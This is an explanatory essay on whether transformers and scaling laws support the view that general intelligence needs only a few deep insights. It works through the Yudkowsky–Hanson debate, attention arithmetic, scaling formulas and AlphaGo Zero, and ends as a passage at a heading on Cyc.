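# Transformer scaling, jagged capabilities and the few-insights view of intelligence

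## What the few-insights view claims and what a transformer is

The few-insights view of intelligence is that a small number of deep discoveries is enough to build a machine with general intelligence, one that can learn and reason about most of the things people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defended this view in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. Hanson expected machine intelligence to resemble most other technology, which works because many people have added tools, fixes and know-how to it over the years.

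A single network design, the transformer, underlies systems that write prose and computer code, read images and prove theorems. These systems are usually called "large language models", a term that has broadened with their abilities. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to large transformer-based models that handle language, code, images or commands to other software. If one design can do all this, perhaps intelligence is simple. But the same systems have a jagged profile, meaning they are expert at some tasks and fail at others that people find as easy or easier. They also owe much of their ability to an enormous store of human writing, which seems closer to Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's. How far the transformer supports the few-insights view depends first on what "few insights" means.

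### Three claims under one name

In this dispute, an insight is a discovery about building or training minds that improves performance across many tasks, while a refinement helps in one place. An architecture is the fixed design of a learning system before it has learned anything, including how its parts connect and how information flows through them. Content is Hanson's word for what the system knows or has learned, including facts, skills and habits.

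Someone who holds that intelligence takes only a few insights may mean any of the following:

- Few discoveries: researchers have to make only a handful of insights before they can build a general intelligence.
- Simple design: the architecture they end up with has a short description.
- Broad reach: one mechanism serves many domains, with no separate machinery for language, vision or arithmetic.

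A system can rest on a few insights and still have a complicated design. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the two debaters' predictions with later events ("FOOM" was their word for a very fast, local jump in one AI's ability), illustrates this with rockets. A few principles explain how a rocket gets off the ground and steers. It moves forward by throwing mass out of the back, and it turns by tilting the exhaust. But a rocket that actually flies also needs pumps, valves, a cooled nozzle, guidance electronics and many other parts that all have to work at once. A general intelligence could also be complicated even if it rests on few insights.

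A simple design can also come at the end of a long search, and the transformer is arguably an example. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) dates the artificial neuron to 1943, the spread of good methods for training neural networks to the 1980s, the graphics chips that made very large networks possible to the 2000s, and the transformer to 2017. How many insights this history contains depends on which developments the historian counts.

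Broad reach is also separate from simple design. A modern processor has a complex design and can run both a spreadsheet and a film on the same circuits, while a thermostat has a simple design and does one thing. In the debate, Yudkowsky claimed that nobody could get roughly human performance at, say, biology research without building a whole mind that could learn many other jobs as well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that this claim is about breadth and leaves open how complicated that mind would be.

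### Four positions

Yudkowsky holds the few-insights view, that a small number of deep discoveries is enough for general intelligence. Hanson holds the many-pieces view, that it takes a great many tools, refinements and stores of knowledge. The scaling view is that researchers have already found the few insights they need, and that most of what else is needed is data and compute (the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds the missing-core view, that intelligence has a simple core algorithm but transformers do not contain it.

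Byrnes and a defender of scaling can agree that intelligence requires only a few insights and disagree completely about whether anyone has found them all, so these views do not fall on a single scale from "simple" to "complicated".

### How a transformer works

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, which they built for machine translation. The best translation systems of the time mostly read a sentence one symbol after another. Each step depended on the one before, so engineers could not split the work on a single sentence across many processors. The transformer compares all the symbols with each other at once. On a standard English-to-German test, it beat the best earlier results by more than two points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

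The language models that came later use the same parts to continue a text from left to right. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token each, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy comes to 27 tokens in Jurafsky and Martin's count. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning (512 numbers in the 2017 design). It also adds numbers that encode the token's position, because the next operation would not otherwise take word order into account.

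That operation is attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show why it is needed with two sentences: the chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired, and the chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide. "It" refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second, so no fixed list of numbers can represent "it" in both. The model has to build a vector for "it" that reflects the surrounding words. A model that reads left to right hasn't seen "tired" or "wide" when it reaches "it", so the sensible vector at that point is a blend of chicken and road.

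Attention blends the vectors by taking a weighted average. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified version, the model scores each token up to and including the current one by multiplying its vector with the current token's vector, number by number, and adding up the products. The score is high when the two vectors are alike. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The current token's new vector is the average of the old vectors under those weights.

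The example below uses invented two-number vectors, where the first number might represent "animal" and the second "place". It includes only three of the tokens to keep the sums short.

| Token | Vector | Score against "it" | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 7.39 | 0.54 |
| road | (0, 2) | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| it | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 3.49 | 0.26 |

The first number of the new vector for "it" is 0.54 × 2 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.26 × 1 = 1.34, and the second is 0.54 × 0 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.53. So the vector for "it" has moved from (1, 0.5) to (1.34, 0.53), mostly towards the chicken, with a little of the road mixed in.

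The full version has one more idea in it. A token plays different parts in the comparison: it asks for information, it advertises what it has, and it hands something over. The model therefore multiplies each vector by three different tables of learned numbers to get a query, a key and a value. It scores queries against keys and averages the values. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V:

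Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. When that happens, training barely changes the model's parameters. The 2017 transformer runs eight of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each has its own tables, so one can capture grammar while another captures what "it" refers to.

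After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token's vector separately. Attention and this network together make one layer, and a transformer is a stack of these layers. Each layer adds its result to the vectors it receives. The 2017 design had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. Current language models have from a dozen to about a hundred layers.

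After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. The same procedure can be applied to anything engineers can split into a sequence of tokens, not just language. To let a model search the web or use a calculator, engineers add those actions to the tokens it can produce.

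The claim that the transformer has a simple design fits the 2017 original better than the models of 2026. Vaswani and colleagues called the original "a new simple network architecture", which seems fair, since it repeats one formula and one small network. Builders have since complicated it, mostly because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 documented model releases and finds the designs diversifying. Some models share keys and values between heads, some let each token consult only a selection of earlier ones, and a growing number mix attention with other mechanisms.

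### Two stages of training

The description so far covers only the architecture. A transformer with random numbers in its tables produces gibberish, and training makes it useful by setting those numbers, called parameters. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. Two teach a model to follow instructions and to give the kind of answer people prefer. The other two matter more for the question of how many insights intelligence takes.

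In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, or other data, one token at a time. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this many times. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the next word is "all", a model that gave it a probability of 0.44 has a loss of 0.82, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

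A model has to learn facts and skills to predict text well. To predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", it needs some arithmetic, and to finish a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it needs to know about Virginia Woolf. Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters are public, has 405 billion of them and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Most of the training text for openly documented models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web.

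This limits what we can conclude from the transformer's simplicity. The architecture can be described briefly, but the trained model also includes 405 billion learned parameters, which are content in Hanson's sense and come from text that people wrote. A proponent of the few-insights view will answer that the simple architecture did the learning. Both points are true, and the two sides disagree about how much of the model's ability to credit to the architecture and how much to the learned parameters.

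The later stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model works on problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its parameters to make the responses rewarded as correct more likely. In a typical school-level problem, a man feeds the birds half a cup of seed twice a day, and the model has to work out how much he needs for December, January and February. The model writes out its reasoning, and the program checks whether its answer is 90 cups. No person has to grade the answers, so the model can practise on a vast number of problems, from school arithmetic to doctoral-level mathematics.

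Trainers can extend the method to less clear-cut tasks by checking the form of an answer. For example, they can ask for an essay with certain keywords and more than thirty sentences and use a program to confirm both, though these checks don't measure the essay's quality. The stage also doesn't replace the others. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers still use large amounts of human feedback to train models that reason at length before answering.

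### Scaling laws

Transformers make better predictions when they are bigger and trained on more data, and the improvement is regular enough to fit with a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Other details of the design, such as the network's width or depth, made very little difference over a wide range.

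The general form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets it out, is:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss on text the model has not seen. C is whatever the builder increases: parameters, data or compute. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, however much they know. A is a positive constant that sets how far above the floor the curve starts. The exponent α, also positive, sets how fast the loss approaches the floor.

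For language models α is often small, so reducing the loss takes large increases in C. To halve the gap between the loss and its floor, a builder has to multiply C by 2 to the power 1/α, which would be 8 if α were one third and 1,024 if α were 0.1.

A more detailed version keeps the model's size and its data apart. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain it term by term:

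L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is again the floor, the second term is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the third is the loss added when there is too little text to learn them from. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a fixed amount of compute forces a choice between a bigger model and more data. The formula became known for getting that choice right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats the growth of compute as perhaps the central trend of the past dozen years of AI, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gave the clearest demonstration that compute can be used inefficiently. It estimated that the compute used to train an existing model, Gopher, would have produced a better model at a quarter of the size with four times as much text. The researchers trained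 such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it outperformed Gopher.

The formula is still only a fit, and it fails outside the conditions it came from. For example, it assumes that the model never sees the same text twice. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, some of them on up to 16 passes over the same data. With enough repetition, the loss stopped falling and began to rise, which the formula cannot reproduce. The rise began sooner in larger models. To account for these results, the team had to add a penalty to the formula that grows with repetition and with the ratio of parameters to fresh text.

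A scaling law predicts loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, and a drop in loss does not by itself show which new tasks a model can do. The law's constants also hold only for a given recipe. A better architecture or better data gives a different curve, so the smoothness of any one curve is not evidence that ideas have stopped mattering. According to an essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, most of the measured gains from better recipes come from better data and from a few changes that help more at larger scale.

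### How evidence moves the odds

All four positions are compatible with much of what has happened. To weigh them against each other, it helps to ask how much more probable a finding is if one position is true than if another is.

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The probability of exactly that result is 0.00109 if the coin is fair, and 0.243 if it is bent so that it lands heads 85 percent of the time. The second probability divided by the first is the likelihood ratio, about 220 in favour of the bent coin. Multiplying the odds from before the tosses by this ratio gives the updated odds. A person who thought a bent coin and a fair one equally likely should now hold odds of about 220 to 1 for bent. A person who thought that only one coin in a thousand is bent should hold odds of about 220 to 1,000, so fair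 is still the better bet.

The same calculation works for theories of intelligence, except that people have to judge the probabilities because nobody can calculate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some finding about transformers has probability 0.8 if the few-insights view is right and 0.4 if the many-pieces view is right. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so someone who began at even odds moves to 2 to 1 in favor of few insights, a modest shift from 50 percent to about 67 percent. A later finding with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 would return them to even odds.

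Now suppose a finding has probability 0.9 on both views. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change, however striking the finding is. The same holds for any finding that both views predict equally well, and a fair amount of popular argument relies on such findings. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, for example, one reader points out that nobody in 2008, including Yudkowsky, would have been surprised to hear that more compute gives gradually better performance on some problems. A chess program on a bigger computer could already search a move or two deeper. The fact that compute helps therefore can't count against Yudkowsky, but the amount of compute the successes took could, because he had put far more weight on algorithms than on hardware.

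One way to spoil the arithmetic is to choose the theory after seeing the result. The 85 percent in the coin example is 17 divided by 20, the value that makes the tosses most probable. Hanada warns that anything between about 70 and 95 percent would fit reasonably well. Similarly, people can always adjust a loosely stated view of intelligence to fit the latest model, so it deserves less credit for the match than a view written down beforehand. Hanson argued in the debate that people are bad at telling a theory that explains the past from one they have bent to fit it, so they should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions.

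The other mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Two findings with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 4 only if someone who already knew the first would still find the second twice as probable under one view as under the other. High scores on two mathematics tests with similar questions are closer to one finding than to two.

The four positions have to be compared in pairs, because a finding that is strong evidence for deciding between two of them may not help with another two. Proof that general intelligence takes only a few insights would support both the scaling view and the missing-core view over Hanson's. It would not help decide between those two, since they differ on whether anyone has found the insights yet.

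## The case that a few deep insights are enough

Yudkowsky and Hanson first argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, then in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem compresses into large insights and how much is unavoidable detail (p. 398). He answered a few days later in a list of positions that he stated but did not defend. He wrote that a mind's intelligence lies in how much it can learn rather than in how much it already knows, that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights" (p. 406).

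His example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of which things influence which others, with probabilities attached. A program can use one to reason backwards from an effect to its likely causes. If the grass is wet, the program raises the probability that it rained. If it then learns that the sprinkler was on, it lowers that probability again. The same rules work for diseases and engine faults.

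### About ten, or one or two

In the live debate, Yudkowsky estimated how many more insights were needed to understand the mind. He used *The MIT Encyclopedia of Cognitive Sciences* as a survey of what people do and don't understand about the subject, and Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, a book on how programs can reason with Bayes nets, as the measure of a single insight. His estimate was about ten more insights of that size: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either" (p. 445). He admitted that this was an intuition he had formed by reading and could not easily quantify.

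A few minutes later Yudkowsky said "one or two" (p. 450), but he was answering a different question. Hanson had argued that one machine in a basement could outgrow the rest of the world only if there were a whole series of powerful design improvements for it to find, and Yudkowsky replied that one or two would be enough. His earlier figure, "about ten", was his estimate of how many discoveries separated the researchers of 2011 from machine intelligence, so it is more relevant to how simple intelligence is.

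He also didn't think that building AI strictly required deep insight. In the 2008 list, the default outcome is a dangerous AI whose builders have only shallow insights. He thought deep insight was needed for a safe AI, one that could rewrite itself many times without changing its values (pp. 403–404). So if engineers reached a general system by trial and error, that would not refute him, although it would be odd to cite it as evidence for the power of deep insights.

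### The argument from brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence was biological. He pointed out that natural selection, a simple and very slow process, produced the human brain, and that the genetic instructions for it are short. People have about thirty thousand genes. Their DNA comes to about 750 megabytes, of which he thought at least 90 percent was junk (p. 444). That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. He thought the brain was simple compared with Windows Vista, and concluded that it probably didn't embody a thousand deep mathematical insights.

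This is weak evidence for a number as low as ten. At 50 characters a line, 75 megabytes holds one and a half million lines of code, enough for thousands of small tricks. The genome also limits only what a person is born with, not what they learn from others over the next twenty years, which was the part Hanson cared about.

People might underrate architecture because all healthy humans have essentially the same mental design (p. 447). Complex machinery has to evolve piece by piece, and each piece has to become nearly universal before the next one can build on it. If a piece of mental machinery needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand (0.5 to the power 10) would have all ten, so selection could hardly favour the complete machine. When one person does a job better than another, the difference often comes from what they have learned, so in everyday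 life content seems to be what matters.

Yudkowsky compared people with chimpanzees to see what architecture contributes. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA and have almost the same brain areas, some of them larger in humans, with perhaps one extra type of neuron (p. 447). They separated about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built complex new machinery. But only humans have an economy and science. Chimpanzees know some things that most people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but there is no field of science where extra knowledge and a nearly human architecture let them outperform people (p. 448). A small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference to what humans can do.

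The last step is an argument from breadth. If intelligence were a bundle of separate abilities, Yudkowsky asked, why weren't there twenty species that each got good at something different (p. 481)? He made a similar argument from human science. Chemistry and biology developed in different places, but both rely on the experimental method, and the specialised skills came later. He concluded that Hanson's position required both that minds need a lot of content and that there be "no master trick to learning or producing content" (p. 482). Yudkowsky thought the master trick was learning itself, whose ideal form is Bayesian updating, the adjustment of odds by likelihood ratios. He conceded that nobody can compute the ideal form in full, so a real mind has to approximate it.

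Hanson accepted that something had changed with humans, but he thought it was probably the ability to pass on culture. Language let people accumulate what they learned, a change that happened only once. He guessed that if someone gave a group of people a better brain design and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them (p. 449). He wasn't even sure that chimpanzees were far behind in raw ability. Most animals are of little use to people, he argued, because they won't take instructions. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Kanzi, an ape who picked up human communication as an infant by watching researchers teach his mother. (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, but he was a bonobo, a close relative.) Yudkowsky said that Kanzi absorbed an amazing amount but still did not become a scientist (p. 455).

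Later evidence somewhat supports Hanson. Peter McCluskey, commenting on a 2017 post by Yudkowsky, cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey asked why a large improvement in general intelligence would be so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that children mature slowly. Another is that social learning is the improvement. That would still be a single design change with huge consequences, as Yudkowsky's view requires, but most of the consequences would come from the content it lets people collect.

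The comparison between apes and humans also covers only a late stage in the evolution of intelligence. Yudkowsky himself called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake" (p. 448). If he is right, the step from ape to human was small, but that doesn't show how many discoveries it takes to build ape-level intelligence from scratch. Only the short genome and his reading of cognitive science support a low number for that earlier stage.

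### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky thought a new Go program was evidence for the few-insights view. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a series of programs to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. One of them had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. These programs were first trained on thousands of games between people. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a version that used no human games.

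AlphaGo Zero started with a single untrained neural network whose only input was the positions of the stones. Earlier versions used two networks, one to choose moves and one to judge who was winning, and some hand-designed features. The new program played against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible moves. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone, so training adjusted the network to predict those moves, as well as who would win. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from, and this cycle continued for millions of games. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days, it was also stronger than Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the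 version that played Lee had used 48.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this for his side for three reasons:

- Human knowledge turned out to be dispensable. DeepMind threw away centuries of openings, tactics and teaching, and the program got better. He had once said, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought that the result bore him out.
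- The system was simple. As he understood Hanson, adapting AI to any one field should take many components that many companies had developed, and a single laboratory should not get far ahead of the others.
- Progress was fast. In about two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and they did it without rewriting themselves. His own argument for rapid progress had relied mostly on AI that improves itself.

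Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general intelligence. Hanson's defenders could now say that the real world holds many facts that are hard to learn, and that people took centuries to collect them. Yudkowsky wrote that if they believed this, they should write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

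Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for such programs. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Software sorts lists better than any person, and linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, uses little more than matrix arithmetic to make better predictions than people do. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another tool of this kind and expected more to come. But programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed, or close to it, and thought that one more general tool was little evidence either way.

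A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool. Earlier Go programs had captured the structure of the game through a complicated combination of parts, and AlphaGo Zero replaced much of it and played better. This is a fair point that Hanson's reply doesn't really address. The method also worked beyond Go. Within weeks, DeepMind had applied it to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and after a day of training the chess version beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But in all these games, both players see everything and the rules are exact. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game where players can see only part of the map, needed human games to get started.

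AlphaGo Zero also needed a lot of experience. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million in its first three days, more than a hundred lifetimes' worth. Other commenters objected that the number of games is a poor measure because people learn Go largely by solving set problems and discussing positions. Even so, AlphaGo Zero showed that a simple architecture can do without human experience when new experience is very easy to generate, not that a better architecture can learn more from the same experience.

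The result is therefore weak evidence on whether intelligence comes from a few insights or many pieces, with a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1. Hanson's view allowed for simple programs that are superb at one thing, and Yudkowsky's view didn't strongly predict the result. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against how fast it would improve, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

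### GPT-3

Hanson had also said that better evidence would come from knowing how complex the strongest and broadest systems are, even while they remain far below human level. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a transformer that could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without being trained for each task separately. After it wrote a working app from a short description, Yudkowsky claimed a substantial victory for his model over Hanson's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, reread the AlphaGo Zero post that year and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-3. He wrote that a standard architecture with a great deal of compute was beating specialised programs, and that it had improved on the previous year's version mainly by being bigger. He added that specialised systems still did better on many individual tasks.

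One of Yudkowsky's reasons does not carry over to GPT-3, though. AlphaGo Zero was narrow and used no human knowledge, whereas GPT-3 was broad but learned almost everything it could do from an enormous amount of human-written text. The strongest evidence against Hanson's view would have been a broad system that worked out for itself what people know, and neither was such a system.

In 2011 Yudkowsky expected an AI to take in much of human knowledge from the internet (pp. 453–454), but only after researchers had found the key insights and built a mind that could understand what it read. With GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a network that at first understood nothing on a very large amount of text, and whatever understanding it has came from that training.

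In September 2021, in a chat published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took to produce systems that generalise, and by how quickly they improved with more compute. He made the same claim that month to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and said Hanson had not thought that something like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky recalled arguing to Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can still design cars. He had therefore expected complex architectures to generalise across domains, but GPT-3 generalised more than he had expected, with a simpler design.

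A result that surprises both sides of a debate can still favour one of them. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a system as simple and general as GPT-3 had a 10 percent chance of existing by 2020 on Yudkowsky's 2008 view and a 2 percent chance on Hanson's. GPT-3 would then favour Yudkowsky's view by 5 to 1, even though he would have bet against such a system. So his claim to have won could be right even if he didn't predict GPT-3, but only if both men held the views he remembers.

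His opinion of GPT-3 also weakens the claim. He told Ngo that it worked through a vast number of memorised shallow patterns, and that he suspected stacking more layers alone would not produce a true general intelligence. If so, the architecture is simple, but most of the ability is in the patterns, which are what Hanson called content.

### What Yudkowsky had predicted

The reviewer in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* did a keyword search of the debate PDF and didn't find the argument about designing cars. Yudkowsky may have made it in the original comment threads, some of which the book leaves out, or somewhere else. The reviewer did find the claim about biology research, which predicts breadth but not a simple design. They thought the general tone of the debate favored Yudkowsky, and that anyone who takes "few insights" to imply a simple architecture should score the point for him. They thought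 the view looked worse as a claim about how researchers make progress, because in their opinion progress since the debate had come mostly from many small improvements.

The transformer is also a different kind of insight from Yudkowsky's examples. Bayes nets and Pearl's work on reasoning under uncertainty are theories of how to think correctly, and the person who programs them in understands why they work. Yudkowsky was wary of methods without that property. In 2011 he complained that people were impressed by neural networks because they could train one without knowing how it worked, as if their ignorance made it work better (p. 460). The transformer is an insight in the broad sense, but it is much less clearly an insight into the nature of intelligence, since the people who build transformers can't fully explain how a trained one works.

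Yudkowsky was more explicit about compute, and his predictions about it held up less well. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" he ranked the quality of minds above their size and speed, and those above their number (p. 601). He expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" (p. 628), and he expected returns on algorithms to dominate once AI began to improve itself (p. 627). He had also estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's (p. 257). But between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and nearly every major advance relied on it. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* awarded two points without reservation, very general architectures to Yudkowsky and the importance of compute and large investment to Hanson.

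Other commenters defended him. One pointed out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, and that people already run language models on laptops. This is relevant because the desktop estimate was about running a mind. The reviewer answered that models that fit on a laptop were much less capable than the largest ones, and that a mind that can't keep learning lacks a large part of intelligence. Another commenter thought that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the transformer paper and their own computers than with modern chips and no paper. That is hard to test, but the first GPT models did need both the transformer and modern chips.

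Yudkowsky later said that recent results took so much compute because of the researchers' cognitive limits, not because of any basic fact about computer science. He may be right. A human brain learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model does, so more efficient methods probably exist. But his explanation replaces a forecast about what people would build with a claim about what somebody could build in principle, and no large training run can be evidence against that claim.

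The error about compute does less damage to the few-insights view than to Yudkowsky's version of it. A few discoveries could be enough even if they need a lot of hardware. Yudkowsky linked the number of insights to the amount of hardware by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he wrote that this tells us very little, because most of the differences between the species "are almost certainly algorithmic" (p. 613). But size is one of the few differences he could point to on a brain scan. If size accounts for most of the gap, his best example instead supports the view that a few insights are enough when run on a much bigger machine.

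## The case for many small pieces and accumulated knowledge

In 1962 the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart explained how computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Early in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, Hanson asked why this team had not left everyone else far behind (pp. 6–10). The team understood the key ideas long before others did, but its tools don't seem to have made it unusually productive, even at improving them. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped the team much. Besides a few key insights, he wrote, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users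 (p. 10).

Engelbart's software didn't change his team's brains, but Yudkowsky expected the large gains to come from changing the machinery that does the thinking. So Hanson needed a reason to believe that minds resemble other tools. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because people want to be near the other people there, and nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well. Nobody expects a genius to discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to build a city that makes the rest obsolete. Cities work because people got many details right. Hanson thought that the parts of a mind depend on each other just as intricately, and that gradual improvement therefore works better than a complete redesign (pp. 231–233).

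This comparison assumes much of what Hanson wanted to prove. Chemistry also used to look like a mass of unrelated recipes, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it became much easier once scientists understood what was going on (pp. 349–350). Hanson answered that some systems really are a mass of details, and that anyone counting on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many it would take. He thought the record so far wasn't encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them soon (p. 351). That seems right, because a poor record of finding insights is evidence about researchers at least as much as about how minds work.

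### Why Hanson expected big insights to be rare

Hanson gave his reasons most fully after the 2011 debate (pp. 496–498). Economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer, and they usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a discovery that improved all of it would have an extraordinarily wide scope.

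He also looked at the three times when growth suddenly became much faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In each case the cause seemed to him to be a better way of spreading innovations, though three cases are limited evidence.

Another of his reasons was the lore among older AI researchers that a new architecture is almost always a rearrangement of older ideas. The transformer fits this fairly well, since translation programs already used attention alongside other components, and the 2017 design kept the attention and dropped much of the rest. But the transformer also shows how much a rearrangement can matter.

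Hanson credited most AI successes to cheaper hardware, which let researchers apply old methods more vigorously, and recent successes to better ways of combining many small contributions. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He expected future superintelligences to get their broad abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and only in small part from new architecture (p. 498).

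### A power law of insights

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that an insight makes a range of problems easier to solve, but replied that insights vary enormously in how many problems they help with. He guessed that their sizes roughly follow a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones (p. 144).

In a power law, each time the size goes up by a fixed factor, the number of insights of that size goes down by a fixed factor. Suppose the broadest insight in some field improves 1,000 tasks, and the others improve 100, 10 or 1. The table shows three power laws that differ only in the factor by which the number of insights grows each time the size falls tenfold.

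| Tasks each insight improves | Shallow law (5 times as many) | Middle law (10 times as many) | Steep law (20 times as many) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 125 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Total improvements | 1,875 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Share from the broadest insight | 53% | 25% | 7% |

Under the shallow law, the six broadest insights provide 1,500 of the 1,875 improvements, or 80 percent. That is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he guessed that about ten insights remained. Under the steep law, the 21 broadest provide only 20 percent, and the rest come from thousands of small ones. Yudkowsky could agree with Hanson that insights follow a power law and still think a few are enough. They would be disagreeing about how steep the law is, which researchers can try to measure.

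The sums in the table are also correct only if each insight adds its improvements independently of the others. Hanson didn't believe insights were independent, since he thought broad innovations need small ones to support them. If a broad insight and fifty small fixes only work together, there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them.

Hanson conceded that broad insights offer a permanent advantage, while a narrow insight is useful only as long as people still face the problems it helps with (p. 144). A trick for tuning a translation program is useless once nobody runs the program, so an old field might owe more to its broad insights than their share of all its discoveries would suggest.

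### Cyc and the need for content

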